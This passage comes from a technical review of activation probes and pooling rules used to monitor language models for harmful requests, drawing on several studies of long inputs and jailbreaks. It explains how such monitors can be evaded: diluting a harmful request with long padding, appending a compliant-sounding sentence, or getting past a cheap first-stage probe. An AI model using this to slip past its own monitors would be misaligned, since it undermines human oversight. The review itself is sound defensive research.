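| 16-token window | 6% | 41% |
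| EMA (α = 0.1) | 5% | 32% |
| 40-token window | 2.5% | 20% |

Some errors may affect a whole text, for example because its subject is close to a dangerous one. *The graph alignment problem* (2024) shows that the maximum of equally correlated normal variables is the sum of a part they all share and the maximum of their independent remainders. If half of the variance is shared, the expected highest score in 900,000 tokens drops from 4.9σ to 3.4σ, so the formula for independent tokens overstates the effect of length. But averaging over a window can't reduce the shared half, so a 16-token window still leaves 53% of the variance. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) describes the same problem in chemical plants, where taking more samples at once reduces only the short-term variation.

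A technical keyword is harder to deal with than noise, because a probe that has learned to associate a word with harm may score it highly every time. Averaging helps if the word appears only once. A one-token spike raises a 16-token average by 1/16 of the spike's height. It raises an exponential moving average (EMA) by a fraction α of its height, which is almost twice as much for the EMA that suppresses independent noise equally well (α = 0.118). A longer window helps little if the word keeps recurring. A keyword that scores 10 points above its surroundings once every 16 tokens raises both a 16-token average and a 160-token average by about 0.6 points.

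He and colleagues found such errors in a probe trained on 16-token averages. It flagged two requests from someone naming fictional diseases for a science-fiction novel, apparently because of the invented names "Neo-Ebola" and "brucillex syndrome". Smoothing with an EMA (α = 0.1) had not prevented the errors. The researchers also put 64 alarming keywords into 448 plainly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo. Every probe had a lower AUROC on these prompts than on the main biology tests, and so did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, so the aggregation rule can't be the only cause. Changes to training can suppress some of the spikes, but He and colleagues report that their own method still gets worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where scores can stay high through long stretches of harmless text.

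### Choosing the window length

A long window suppresses more noise but dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose a text has 3,000 tokens with independent noise in their scores, and a harmful passage raises the score of each of its tokens by the same amount. The next table shows how large that increase must be, in units of σ, for the passage to reach the highest window average that harmless text typically produces. The windows are those of Kramár and colleagues (10 tokens), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (16), and McKenzie and colleagues (40), with plain averaging in each.

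| Harmful passage | Max pooling | 10-token window | 16-token window | 40-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 20 tokens | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 tokens | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The best window is generally about as long as the passage, but the developer doesn't know that length in advance. The 40-token window is the best of the four for a 100-token passage, but worse than no averaging for a four-token passage.

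Statisticians have studied this problem using the scan statistic, which searches a sequence for a stretch with a raised average. One approach is to try every window length at once. Walther notes that there are many more short windows than long ones, so chance alone produces more extreme results among the short ones. If all lengths share one threshold, it must be high enough to rule out those chance results, and the search loses power to detect long, weak signals.

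The remedy is to give each window length its own threshold. After dividing each window's average by its standard deviation, the typical highest value for windows of length w in a sequence of n observations is about √(2 ln(n/w)), and the threshold can vary with that value. In very long sequences, searching all window lengths this way detects signals almost as well as knowing the right length beforehand. At realistic sequence lengths, it overcorrects and loses power on short signals. *Calibrating the scan statistic* (2020), by Walther and Perry, presents three alternatives that work well across a range of signal lengths. One of them, the blocked scan, groups windows of similar length and sets each group's false-alarm rate directly. It doesn't require normally distributed noise, so it seems the most natural choice for probes. A developer could estimate the rates from harmless texts, and running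 several windows over the same token scores adds little computation.

Factories have faced the same choice with EMAs since 1959, when S. W. Roberts proposed using one to monitor production. An EMA chart raises an alarm when the running average of a measurement drifts too far from its target. Lucas and Saccucci calculated how quickly such charts react when their limits allow one false alarm per 500 measurements on average. After a lasting shift of 0.5 standard deviations, a chart without averaging (α = 1) takes 201 measurements to raise the alarm, and one with α = 0.1 takes 31. After a shift of 4 standard deviations, the chart without averaging is faster, taking 1.2 measurements compared with 2.2.

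Stricter limits on false alarms also favor longer averaging. For a shift of 2σ, the best α falls from about 0.5 at one false alarm per 100 measurements to less than 0.3 at one per 5,000. Probes need far stricter limits than these, since a monitor that flags only 1% of harmless 3,000-token texts can raise only about one false alarm per 300,000 tokens. Lucas and Saccucci also found that, apart from very short waits, the time until a false alarm is distributed nearly as if each measurement had a fixed chance of causing one. The formula at the start of this section is therefore still a reasonable approximation for an EMA with independent noise, with p as the chance of an alarm per token.

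Long averaging also did better in the only direct test on probes here. When He and colleagues raised α from 0.1 to 0.7 on a Llama model, detection got worse with every increase, in both biology and chemistry. But their exchanges were long, and harmful content may have continued through much of them, so the result doesn't show that α = 0.1 would be best for a single harmful sentence in a long document.

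Lucas and Saccucci also considered adding a second, higher limit for single measurements, so that a chart can catch both large sudden shifts and small lasting ones. In a probe, that would bring back some of the sensitivity to keywords. For data with occasional outliers, they tested a rule that ignores one extreme measurement but raises an alarm after two in a row. That rule would help less with keywords, since a technical term often spans several tokens.

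### Adjusting the threshold or adding a second check

A developer can raise the threshold as the text gets longer. Under max pooling with normal, independent scores, keeping the FPR at 1% would require a threshold of 4.0σ at 300 tokens and 5.6σ at 900,000. A harmful passage whose highest score is 5σ would then trigger the monitor in the short text but not in the long one. Adding text at the end still can't lower the maximum, but it can raise the threshold above that maximum, so padding becomes useful to an attacker again, though far less useful than against the mean. In a streaming monitor, the padding has to come before the passage to raise the threshold in time to prevent a flag.

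Another option is to keep a single threshold and set it on long harmless texts. The threshold is then much higher than short texts need, so the monitor misses more of the harmful short ones. Kramár and colleagues instead chose thresholds without any long texts, and their MultiMax and EMA probes flagged a much larger share of long harmless texts than of short ones.

Calibration also needs many long texts. The 812 harmless ones in Kramár and colleagues' test set contain more than 700 million tokens, enough for over two million texts of 300 tokens. Yet at an FPR of 0.1%, a monitor would flag fewer than one of the 812 on average, which is too few to set a threshold. The texts were also all coding requests combined with open-source code, and a threshold that suits them may not suit novels or legal files. Training the probe on long texts is a more thorough remedy, but it took 22 times the computing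 resources because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

The remaining option is to accept the false alarms and have a slower classifier check them, as some deployed systems do. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system lets a text through if its probe score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends everything in between to a language model. To choose the thresholds, they start by sending every text to the language model. They then let the probe decide more of the texts, working inward from both ends of the score range and beginning with those that add the least error for each language model call saved.

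A second check takes time and computation, especially for long texts. If the probe flags 59% of them, much of the saving from using a probe is lost. The second classifier also can't catch harmful texts that scored below the lower threshold, because it never receives them. It removes false alarms only where its errors differ from the probe's. The innocent keyword prompts of He and colleagues lowered the performance of a fine-tuned classifier about as much as that of the probes, so a second classifier of that kind might make some of the same mistakes.

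## Comparisons on ordinary test data

Averaging dilutes a few high scores among many ordinary ones, while taking the maximum is vulnerable to stray high scores in harmless texts. Which problem matters more in real texts depends on how the evidence is spread across tokens, which we can't settle by arithmetic alone. Suppose every text has 100 tokens with independent, normally distributed scores, and there are two kinds of harmful text. In one, every token scores 0.3 standard deviations higher than it would in a harmless text. In the other, one token scores 4 standard deviations higher and the rest are ordinary. The table gives the AUROC of each rule.

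| Rule | Every token slightly higher | One token much higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Max | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The ranking of the rules reverses even when nobody is trying to evade the monitor, so the result of a comparison depends partly on the test set. This accounts for much of the disagreement among published comparisons. The rest seems to come from differences in training, in when the monitor makes its decision, and in what researchers mean by max pooling.

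### Labels that depend on the whole text

McKenzie and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of simple rules. They trained a probe with each of six rules to detect high-stakes conversations, using layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and the same roughly 8,000 training texts each time. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the texts by first inventing pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then writing what a person in each might say. In one pair, residents of a coastal town want evidence against a chemical plant that dumps waste into the sea, and a teacher wants to renew students' interest in composting.

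The six test sets are quite different from this. They contain chatbot conversations, exchanges in which a model uses software tools, medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. Average length ranges from 23 tokens for the harmful prompts to 804 for the tool-use exchanges. GPT-4o also labeled the test sets. When the researchers labeled 20 texts from each set by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with one another 78% of the time, so the concept is somewhat fuzzy.

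Attention, softmax weighting and the mean did best, with only small differences among them. Attention led on the development data, and softmax led slightly on the test data. The last-token rule did poorly throughout. The maximum and the 40-token window came close to the best methods on only one dataset, the doctor-patient conversations.

McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to labels that depend on the whole conversation, since only the three leading rules use every token. They suggest the doctor–patient set is an exception because specific words may decide its labels. But that set has only 86 test conversations. At an AUROC of 0.9, sampling error alone is about ±0.07, so I would not draw strong conclusions from this exception.

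The explanation is plausible, and some individual errors fit it. The attention probe classified a message as high-stakes when its author had only fetched a food delivery through emergency exit doors. The probe changed its decision when the researchers removed the word "emergency". A single word can have at least as much influence when a probe uses the maximum token score.

Attention can also cause a probe to miss a high-stakes request. In a request about a signal jammer, the token score was highest at "jammer", but the query gave the most weight to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the request as low-stakes. Taking the maximum token score would have kept the score at "jammer".

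The maximum may also have done poorly because of training. Each probe was trained with the same rule it later ran with, and max pooling can be a poor rule to train with, as Wang and colleagues found for sound detectors. The comparison can't show whether a rule combines scores badly or is hard to train with. The 40-token window had another disadvantage on the harmful prompts, since a typical prompt of 23 tokens is too short to fill it. If the rule then averages whatever tokens there are, it gives the same result as the mean.

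With few training texts, the mean was the strongest of the three leading methods. Attention and softmax weighting needed more texts to reach their best results. This makes sense for attention, which has to learn a query as well as the token scores.

The differences among the leading rules are small compared with what they all miss. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe detects 43% of positive cases, while the best language model used as a classifier detects 55%. Some of the missed evidence isn't in the text, so no way of combining token scores can recover it. In the tool-use set, for example, a routine request for a stock price can be high-stakes because the model is supplying a financial company with real-time trading information.

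Kramár and colleagues also found attention at or near the top in tests on public datasets, separate from their cyberattack research. They used Gemma-2 9B, an openly available Google model, and datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. The tasks include judging whether a statement is true, whether an act is ethical, and whether a news item is about politics. For each of nine datasets, they trained every type of probe 100 times from different random starting values and recorded the median AUROC.

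Across the nine datasets, the median score was 0.983 for plain attention with ten heads and 0.979 for both MultiMax and attention within rolling windows. Two designs from an automated search tied with plain attention. The three hand-designed rules differed most on a dataset of everyday moral judgments, where attention scored 0.94, MultiMax 0.92 and the rolling version 0.91. On the other eight datasets, they were within about 0.01 of one another.

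Here the training and test texts came from the same datasets, so the attention probe's query was applied to the kinds of tokens it had been trained to weigh. Kramár and colleagues suggest that attention may be the best choice when deployment doesn't differ much from training. On very long inputs, which did differ from the training data, attention probes missed most attacks. MultiMax's advantage therefore seems limited to conditions that these public datasets don't contain.

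Changing the rule after training lowered scores slightly. Probes trained with rolling windows and then run with MultiMax had a median score of 0.976, and their score on the moral judgments fell from 0.91 to 0.89. The experiment provides little evidence about the mean. A linear mean probe scored only 0.81, but the researchers attribute this to training settings they had chosen for probes at least ten times larger. A logistic regression from the earlier research scored 0.95 on the same datasets.

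### Evidence near the end

The last-token rule did badly on high-stakes conversations but came first in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, an audit by Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026). Their probe judges whether a described case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The cases cover 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, and every text is shorter than 512 tokens. The researchers first deleted a field that stated each case's outcome, since it gave away the answer.

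The probe reads activations from Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model. Its weight vector is the difference between the average activations of compliant and violating texts, so it needs no further training. Using the last token gave an AUROC of 0.952, while the maximum gave 0.885 and the mean over all tokens gave 0.853. The mean was significantly worse than the last token in 15 of the 20 areas.

Each text in the audit contains a rule followed by a case. In further experiments there, deleting the rule left the last-token AUROC essentially unchanged, at 0.955, while deleting the case lowered it to 0.563. Nearly all the usable evidence was therefore in the case, and a mean over the whole text diluted it with tokens from the rule. A mean over only the response tokens, which presumably leaves out the rule, scored 0.932, recovering about four-fifths of the gap.

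The last token's success also depended on the layout. When Sadhu and colleagues put the rule at the end instead, the AUROC fell to 0.668. The final activation can draw on the whole text in either order, but it evidently reflected the most recent text. The two results don't contradict each other, because high-stakes conversations have no fixed layout and the decisive part can come anywhere.

The absolute scores in this audit overstate how well the probes work. The researchers chose the best layer of the model on separate validation data, and this choice alone gave a random weight vector an average AUROC of 0.71. In nine of the 20 areas, the mean over all tokens did no better than such random vectors could. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.896, higher than both the maximum and the mean.

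The 0.885 result for the maximum may be weak evidence of how well taking the highest token score works. The method turns each text into one vector before scoring it, so the researchers probably took the highest value in each dimension of the activation across all tokens, which can lose a high token score completely.

### Training texts that differ from test texts

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) compares the last token, the mean and the maximum on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The probe predicts from the activations for the prompt and the reasoning whether the answer will be harmful. The study covers seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and its labels come from another classifier's judgment of the final answer.

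Averaged over all models and four kinds of training data, the AUROC was 0.925 for the maximum, 0.913 for the mean and 0.720 for the last token. Both rules that use many tokens worked well, and the maximum beat the mean in only 18 of the 28 combinations of model and training data. With one kind of training data, the mean was ahead by about 0.09 in AUROC on both Gemma models.

In this case, the evidence was spread through the text. Detection improved gradually as the probe processed more of the reasoning, and the reading at a single token was unreliable. The last-token probability changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

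How far the last token fell behind depended on the training data. The next table averages the published results over the seven models.

| Training data | Last token | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning, labeled by its answer | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Messages from existing datasets | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| The same messages inside a question about harm | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
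| Responses alone inside such a question | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The last token scored about 0.10 below the mean when the training data came from the model's own reasoning. It scored 0.31 below the mean, barely better than chance, when the training data was responses alone inside a question. This is probably because the final token of such a question has little in common with the final token of a reasoning trace, so weights that fit one don't fit the other. The mean and the maximum use many positions, so they depend less on any one of them.

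"Max" again has a different meaning here, because the probe takes the highest value of each learned feature rather than the highest token score, much like Fujikawa and Sato's factual-error classifier. So this strong result and the weak one from McKenzie and colleagues concern different rules.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) also found that combining information from all of a response's tokens worked better than relying on one token when the test data differed from the training data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, they trained more than 2,000 probes on question answering and summarization to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. They kept the amount of training data constant and made it less like the test data in five steps, from the same dataset to a single dataset for a different task. When training and test data matched, design choices of this kind often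 made almost no difference.

An ordinary test set can therefore hide much of the difference between probes that appears when the training and test data don't match. The study's comparison of layers is an example. It scores probes by how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the least certain ones are discarded, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a middle-layer probe scored 0.63 and a top-layer probe 0.54 when the training data matched the test data. After training on one other dataset for the same task, they scored 0.26 and −0.12, which widened the gap from 0.09 to 0.38.

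Both of these probes averaged over the response's tokens, so averaging alone did not make them robust. A much simpler measure, the probability the model assigns to its own answer, scored 0.57 on the same answers and needs no training data. On long answers, the probes in this comparison were mostly close to chance once the data changed. Stacey and colleagues average only over the response, as does the better of the two means in the compliance audit, so a long prompt does not dilute the average.

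### The same texts, a different decision

The ranking of the rules can change even when the texts stay the same. *When Do Model Internals Help?* compares four rules for combining token scores on the own responses of Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available Alibaba model. The probes judge whether a response is unsafe, first from the complete text and then while the model is still writing. For the second task, the researchers set thresholds using the highest score each safe calibration response reached.

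| Rule | AUROC, complete response | Harmful responses caught during writing | Safe responses flagged during writing | Median point of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% of the way through |
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% | 26% |
| 16-token window | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15% |

The mean is the best rule for complete responses. While a response is still being written, the window catches about as many harmful responses as the mean, with roughly a fifth of the false alarms and in half the time. The mean reacts slowly when harmful content begins partway through, and it is noisy at the start, when it covers only a few tokens.

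The last-token rule drops from second place to last. A streaming monitor that checks the newest token each time is effectively max pooling over the tokens it checks, using weights the probe learned from final tokens. Stray high scores then cause false alarms, most of which are prevented by averaging scores over the window.

Even for complete responses, AUROC doesn't show some differences that a developer would notice. With thresholds meant to flag 1% of safe responses, the mean and attention both flagged 3.9% of them, but the mean caught 89.6% of harmful responses and attention caught 85.5%. The window caught 92.8% but also flagged 6.8% of safe responses, so its higher catch rate alone doesn't show that it is the better rule.

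### Fit to the label and resistance to evasion

Comparisons like these can help a developer choose a rule that suits the label. If the label depends on the whole conversation, the mean or attention is a sensible starting point. If the evidence is always in one part of the text, the probe should score that part. It is best to compare the rules on the developer's own traffic, because a change in layout or training data can reverse their ranking.

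Performance on ordinary test data doesn't measure how well a rule resists someone who adapts, and the compliance audit contains a small demonstration. The last-token probe had the highest AUROC of the four pooling choices. But when Sadhu and colleagues added one sentence in a compliant tone to the end of each text, the probe missed 72.4% of the violations it had previously flagged. The word-counting classifier had a lower AUROC but missed only 3.4% of those it had flagged. A misleading sentence at the beginning barely affected the probe. Sadhu and colleagues added the same sentence to every text and did not adjust it in response to the probe's decisions, whereas a determined user would.

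McKenzie and colleagues tried their hand-written prompts only on the attention probe, so their results don't show which rules best resist evasion. A rule that ranks low on ordinary data isn't necessarily easy to evade. Max pooling protects against text added at the end, whatever its AUROC. But that protection is useful only for harmful texts that score above the threshold before anything is added, and in the high-stakes comparison the maximum was worse than the mean at telling the two kinds of text apart.

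## Tests with very long inputs and known jailbreaks

Very long prompts can dilute a harmful request even when nobody is trying to evade the monitor. For example, a user may paste in a whole software project, leaving one harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Anthropic researchers stopped averaging token scores for this reason in 2025, and Google DeepMind researchers measured the benefits and drawbacks of such a change in 2026. Both groups also tested their probes on known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

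### From the mean to a moving average

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes to recognize prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. Their training set had about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models wrote all of them, and many had been translated, inserted into a jailbreak template, or otherwise altered. Around 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions altered in similar ways, including some not used in the training set. Another 2,500 came from testers who had obtained harmful answers from other Claude models.

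Because dilution made the mean probe perform worse on long prompts, the researchers also ran it with the highest value of an exponential moving average (EMA). They then compared both versions with language models of several sizes that they had fine-tuned as classifiers, using log-space AUROC. The mean probe did worse than the smallest of these models, which needs about 0.6% of the monitored model's computation. The EMA probe ranked between the models that need 2% and 9%, at a cost of its own of around 0.1%. (The costs are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.)

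These scores cover the whole test set, so they don't separate the gain on long prompts from the gain on short ones. A third probe did about as well as the EMA without combining any token scores. The researchers appended a question asking whether the text was harmful and scored only the last token of that question, so information from the earlier tokens is combined inside the model. Processing the extra text adds about 3% to the compute.

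The EMA probe also worked well as a first filter before the largest classifier. It cut computation more than tenfold without significantly reducing detection. In some settings, the pair did slightly better than the large classifier alone because the two made different mistakes on harmless prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this advantage may not hold against an attacker, who would only have to get a prompt past the probe to keep the large classifier from checking it.

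Nobody had attacked these probes directly. If someone did, their ranking against the small classifiers could change, partly because a probe is built into the model the attacker is targeting.

### One linear probe under two rules

Kramár and colleagues tested the same rule change on much longer texts. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to detect because they closely resemble requests from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming questions.

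The training set was small, with 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The training data and the validation data used to set thresholds contained no very long texts. The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

The long test texts approach a million tokens. The harmless ones combine a coding request with open-source code. In the attacks, a harmful request comes before the code, after it, or just before the last of several code repositories. After the researchers removed requests that also appeared in the training data, 436 long attacks remained. Nearly all of the published miss rates match a whole number of texts divided by 231, so the researchers probably scored 231 attacks. If so, one text changes the miss rate by 0.4 percentage points.

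To rank the probes, Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates into one number:

weighted error = (5 × average miss rate + 2 × average FPR on security questions + 50 × average FPR on ordinary texts) / 57

The best-controlled comparison is between two linear probes that the researchers trained as mean probes. They then scored one with the mean of its token scores and the other with the highest value of an exponential moving average (EMA, α = 0.5) of its token scores. The two probes may have had different starting values, because the researchers selected each by validation error, which depends on the scoring rule.

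| Test texts | Mean | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 11.37% |
| Long attacks | 99.13% | 1.73% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 5.41% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.95% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 14.15% |
| **Harmless texts flagged** | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 1.05% | 1.01% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% |
| Short security questions | 11.41% | 16.78% |
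| Security conversations over several turns | 8.20% | 75.41% |

Dilution can explain why the EMA catches more attacks. Suppose a request has 20 tokens that each score 6 points above the surrounding code. In a text of 900,000 tokens, those tokens raise the mean by about 0.0001 points, which is too little for any practical threshold to detect. A looser threshold for short ordinary prompts can't explain the difference, because both probes flag about 1% of them.

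The EMA result also indicates that, in nearly all of these texts, some tokens of the request still had high scores after hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. Arithmetic alone could not establish this, because earlier text affects every later activation and might have lowered those scores. Stray high scores in the code can explain only a small part of the detections, since the same probe flagged 13.55% of harmless texts with similar code.

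The change caused those false alarms because, with α = 0.5, a few stray high scores in a row can trigger the probe anywhere in the code. There were still fewer false alarms than independent errors would produce, probably because high scores in harmless code cluster in certain texts. Even if the short prompts had 10,000 tokens each, independent errors would raise an FPR of 1% to about 60% at 900,000 tokens.

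False alarms are even more common on harmless security conversations, although these texts are much shorter. They are full of the vocabulary of real attacks, and a short stretch of it is enough to cause a false alarm. The validation data contained no such conversations, so the choice of threshold could not account for them.

The EMA probe has a higher weighted error than the mean probe, 8.63% compared with 6.18%. About 70% of the EMA probe's weighted error comes from the long ordinary prompts. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. With the same thresholds, the EMA probe would have the lower error if that weight were less than about six. A developer who sends flagged texts to a second classifier might well choose a weight that low.

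The threshold affects a probe's error rates as much as the rule for combining token scores does. In an earlier version of their analysis, Kramár and colleagues gave a missed attack a fifth of its final weight, which led to stricter thresholds for flagging text. They raised the weight because the probes missed too many attacks. With the stricter threshold, the EMA probe flagged 4.19% of long harmless texts and missed 4.76% of long attacks, but it missed 18.10% of short attacks, compared with 11.37% in the final analysis.

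### Attention, MultiMax and rolling windows

The more elaborate probes first pass each activation through a small neural network. The table shows their results on the long texts and their weighted error over all test sets. Unless noted otherwise, the probes have ten heads and were trained only on short texts.

| Rule in training | Rule in use | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged | Weighted error |
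|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, with long texts | Attention | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | MultiMax | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Attention | MultiMax | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| Attention in rolling windows | Attention in rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention in rolling windows | MultiMax | 1.73% | 1.85% | 2.50% |

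Attention failed on long attacks almost as badly as the mean, although on short attacks it missed only 9.98%. Learned weights delay dilution without preventing it. If each harmful token counts 148 times as much as a harmless one, as in the earlier example, a 20-token request has only 0.3% of the total weight in a text of 900,000 tokens. It then raises the score by about 0.02 points. (The paper at one point describes attention's problem on long texts as too many false alarms, but in its results the probe raised none and missed the attacks.)

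Training on long texts solved the problem, so attention can evidently learn to weight harmful tokens heavily enough relative to harmless ones. The cost of training rose 22-fold because of the memory problem described earlier. In Llama-3.3-70B, the activations from one layer for a million tokens would take up about 16 gigabytes, at two bytes per number. Kramár and colleagues had to keep moving data in and out of the processors' memory and process it in small batches. A custom data pipeline increased processor utilization about fivefold and made such training stable.

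Because probes are small, a developer might accept a 22-fold increase in the cost of training one. But that cost recurs whenever an update to the language model requires a new probe, and researchers comparing thousands of designs would incur it for each one.

MultiMax misses almost no long attacks, because harmless tokens can't lower a maximum. Its false alarm rate is 7.76% with ten heads and 82.14% with twenty. Part of this difference arises because MultiMax adds up the heads' highest scores, and that total rises with text length. Doubling the number of heads doubles the rise, but if the heads vary independently, the spread between texts of the same length grows only by a factor of 1.4.

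Catching every long attack means very little when the probe also flags 82.14% of long harmless texts. Attention in rolling windows gives much stronger evidence, as it caught 97% of long attacks and flagged only 1.23% of long harmless texts. Text outside a window doesn't dilute the highest window average, and averaging within the window softens isolated high scores. Doubling the number of heads to twenty did no comparable harm here, as the probe flagged 1.0% of long harmless texts and missed 5.19% of long attacks.

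### Changing the rule after training

The probe in the table that was trained with attention but used with MultiMax flagged 43.97% of long harmless texts. This is probably because attention training does little to reduce high scores on tokens with low weights. A harmless token with a score of 6 and a weight of 0.001 adds only 0.006 to the result during training, but MultiMax ignores the weights and can use the full score of 6.

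Training in rolling windows limits such scores. The weights in each ten-token window add up to 1, so at least one token in every window must count, and a high window average in a harmless text raises the training error. When Kramár and colleagues ran this probe with MultiMax, it flagged only 1.85% of long harmless texts. Changing the rule after training can therefore work, but whether it does depends on which scores the training rule constrained.

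The EMA probes have a similar mismatch, since they learn from averages over whole texts but score single tokens, which vary much more. To deal with this, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used regularization, a penalty on large weights in training. They made it 100 times stronger for the mean and EMA probes than for those that read only the last token, because otherwise the token-by-token scores could cause numerical problems. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later smoothed the scores during training and gave more weight to high-scoring tokens, and they describe both changes as crucial to performance.

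In a smaller experiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found less encouraging results for such changes. It computed weight vectors from average activations and scored each text by its highest token score. This was never better than scoring the last token with a vector fitted to that token. Using max pooling with last-token vectors lowered AUROC by up to 0.10. The study did not test very long texts, where taking the maximum can help most.

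A mismatch between validation and test data also makes results depend more on chance. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe with twenty heads, trained with rolling windows and run with MultiMax. Their earlier analysis used stricter thresholds than the final one, and in it the probe flagged fewer short ordinary prompts (0.21%, compared with 0.4%) but more long ones (19.33%, compared with 6.53%). A stricter threshold on the same probe could not have raised either rate, so the two analyses must have selected versions with different starting values. The validation data had no long texts, so it could not be used to identify which of the 100 versions would perform well on them.

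Weighted error varied widely across versions of that probe. It was 7.6% for the median version, 4.5% for the selected one, and 2.2% for the one that happened to do best on the test data. The corresponding figures for a probe that used attention in rolling windows, both in training and in use, were 2.7%, 2.6% and 2.2%. This smaller variation gives a developer who cannot test on long texts a good reason to prefer the rolling-window probe, apart from its average performance.

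### An automated search for better rules

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system, to search for new probe designs. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write variations of a computer program, tests each one and builds further variations on those that score best. Starting from a simple attention probe, it produced about 2,500 designs.

The search found rules based on maxima, although nobody had supplied one. An early design is MultiMax with a learned weight for each head instead of a plain sum over heads. The final design takes the highest and lowest values of each learned feature across the text and combines them with more learned weights.

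This result supports maxima less strongly than an independent rediscovery would, because AlphaEvolve's score included misses on long attacks and, according to the paper's appendix, false alarms on long harmless texts. The search therefore rewarded designs that handle long texts well, whereas the researchers selected their own probes without any long texts. The result does suggest that taking a maximum is a natural solution when the score includes long texts.

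The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless texts. Its weighted error was 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the attention probe. This improvement was smaller than the scores during the search had suggested. Kramár and colleagues believe some of the early progress came from lucky starting values, which they tried to counter by training each candidate several times.

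The differences among the best designs are too small to rank them. The researchers repeatedly resampled the 100 training runs of each design and checked how often one would beat another. Attention in rolling windows beat ordinary attention in more than 99.6% of the resamples, but it beat the final AlphaEvolve design in only 51% and the version run with MultiMax in 48%. These percentages reflect only random variation between training runs. They don't show how the ranking would change with other test texts, and the long ones are all code.

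For further experiments, the researchers chose the probe that uses rolling-window attention in both training and use, because its error bars were much narrower than those of the MultiMax version. They declined to recommend one design for all cases.

### Long texts in other experiments

Two later studies on openly available models also found that maxima work better when the evidence is short and the text is long. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) hid passages with personal information in half of about 1,100 documents, each cut to 2,048 tokens. A small neural network given the average activation of Qwen3.5-9B identified these documents with 72% accuracy, while MultiMax reached 100%.

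MultiMax raised no false alarms there, unlike in the Gemini experiment, but the training documents were as long as the test documents. With only 100 test documents, a probe with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would have a fair chance of raising none. The two probes also read different layers of the model, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

Fujikawa and Sato tested how well classifiers detect factual errors in language models' answers of different lengths. On answers from Mistral-Nemo, their max-based classifier beat the mean by 0.081 AUROC at up to 256 tokens and by 0.121 at up to 1,024 tokens. Their maximum is over learned features, not token scores, but dilution should affect the mean in the same way. On the largest model they tested, other ways of combining token scores came within about 0.005 of the maximum, so a hard maximum isn't always necessary at these lengths.

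The advantage of taking a maximum can disappear on new kinds of text. Zhang and colleagues trained MultiMax to recognize unsafe prompts in several languages, most of them shorter than 50 tokens. It reached an accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 74.1% for a network that reads only the last token. On a different public collection of prompts, both fell to 69.0%. Such short prompts contained little harmless text to dilute the evidence, so taking a maximum could not help with the change in prompts.

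Long texts also cause trouble for language models used as classifiers. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.41% of long attacks, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06%. *LongGuard* measured the same weakness in 15 versions of published guardrail models. Lengthening unsafe texts from 256 to about 32,000 words with neutral text from Wikipedia reduced the share of them that the models caught by 50 percentage points on average.

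*LongGuard* then tested length without dilution by repeating the unsafe text until it filled the same space. Detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss with neutral text therefore came from the shrinking share of unsafe material, though length alone also reduced detection. Splitting the text into chunks and checking each one improved detection considerably. Chunking is the text-classifier counterpart of an activation probe's rolling window.

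### Known jailbreaks and rewritten requests

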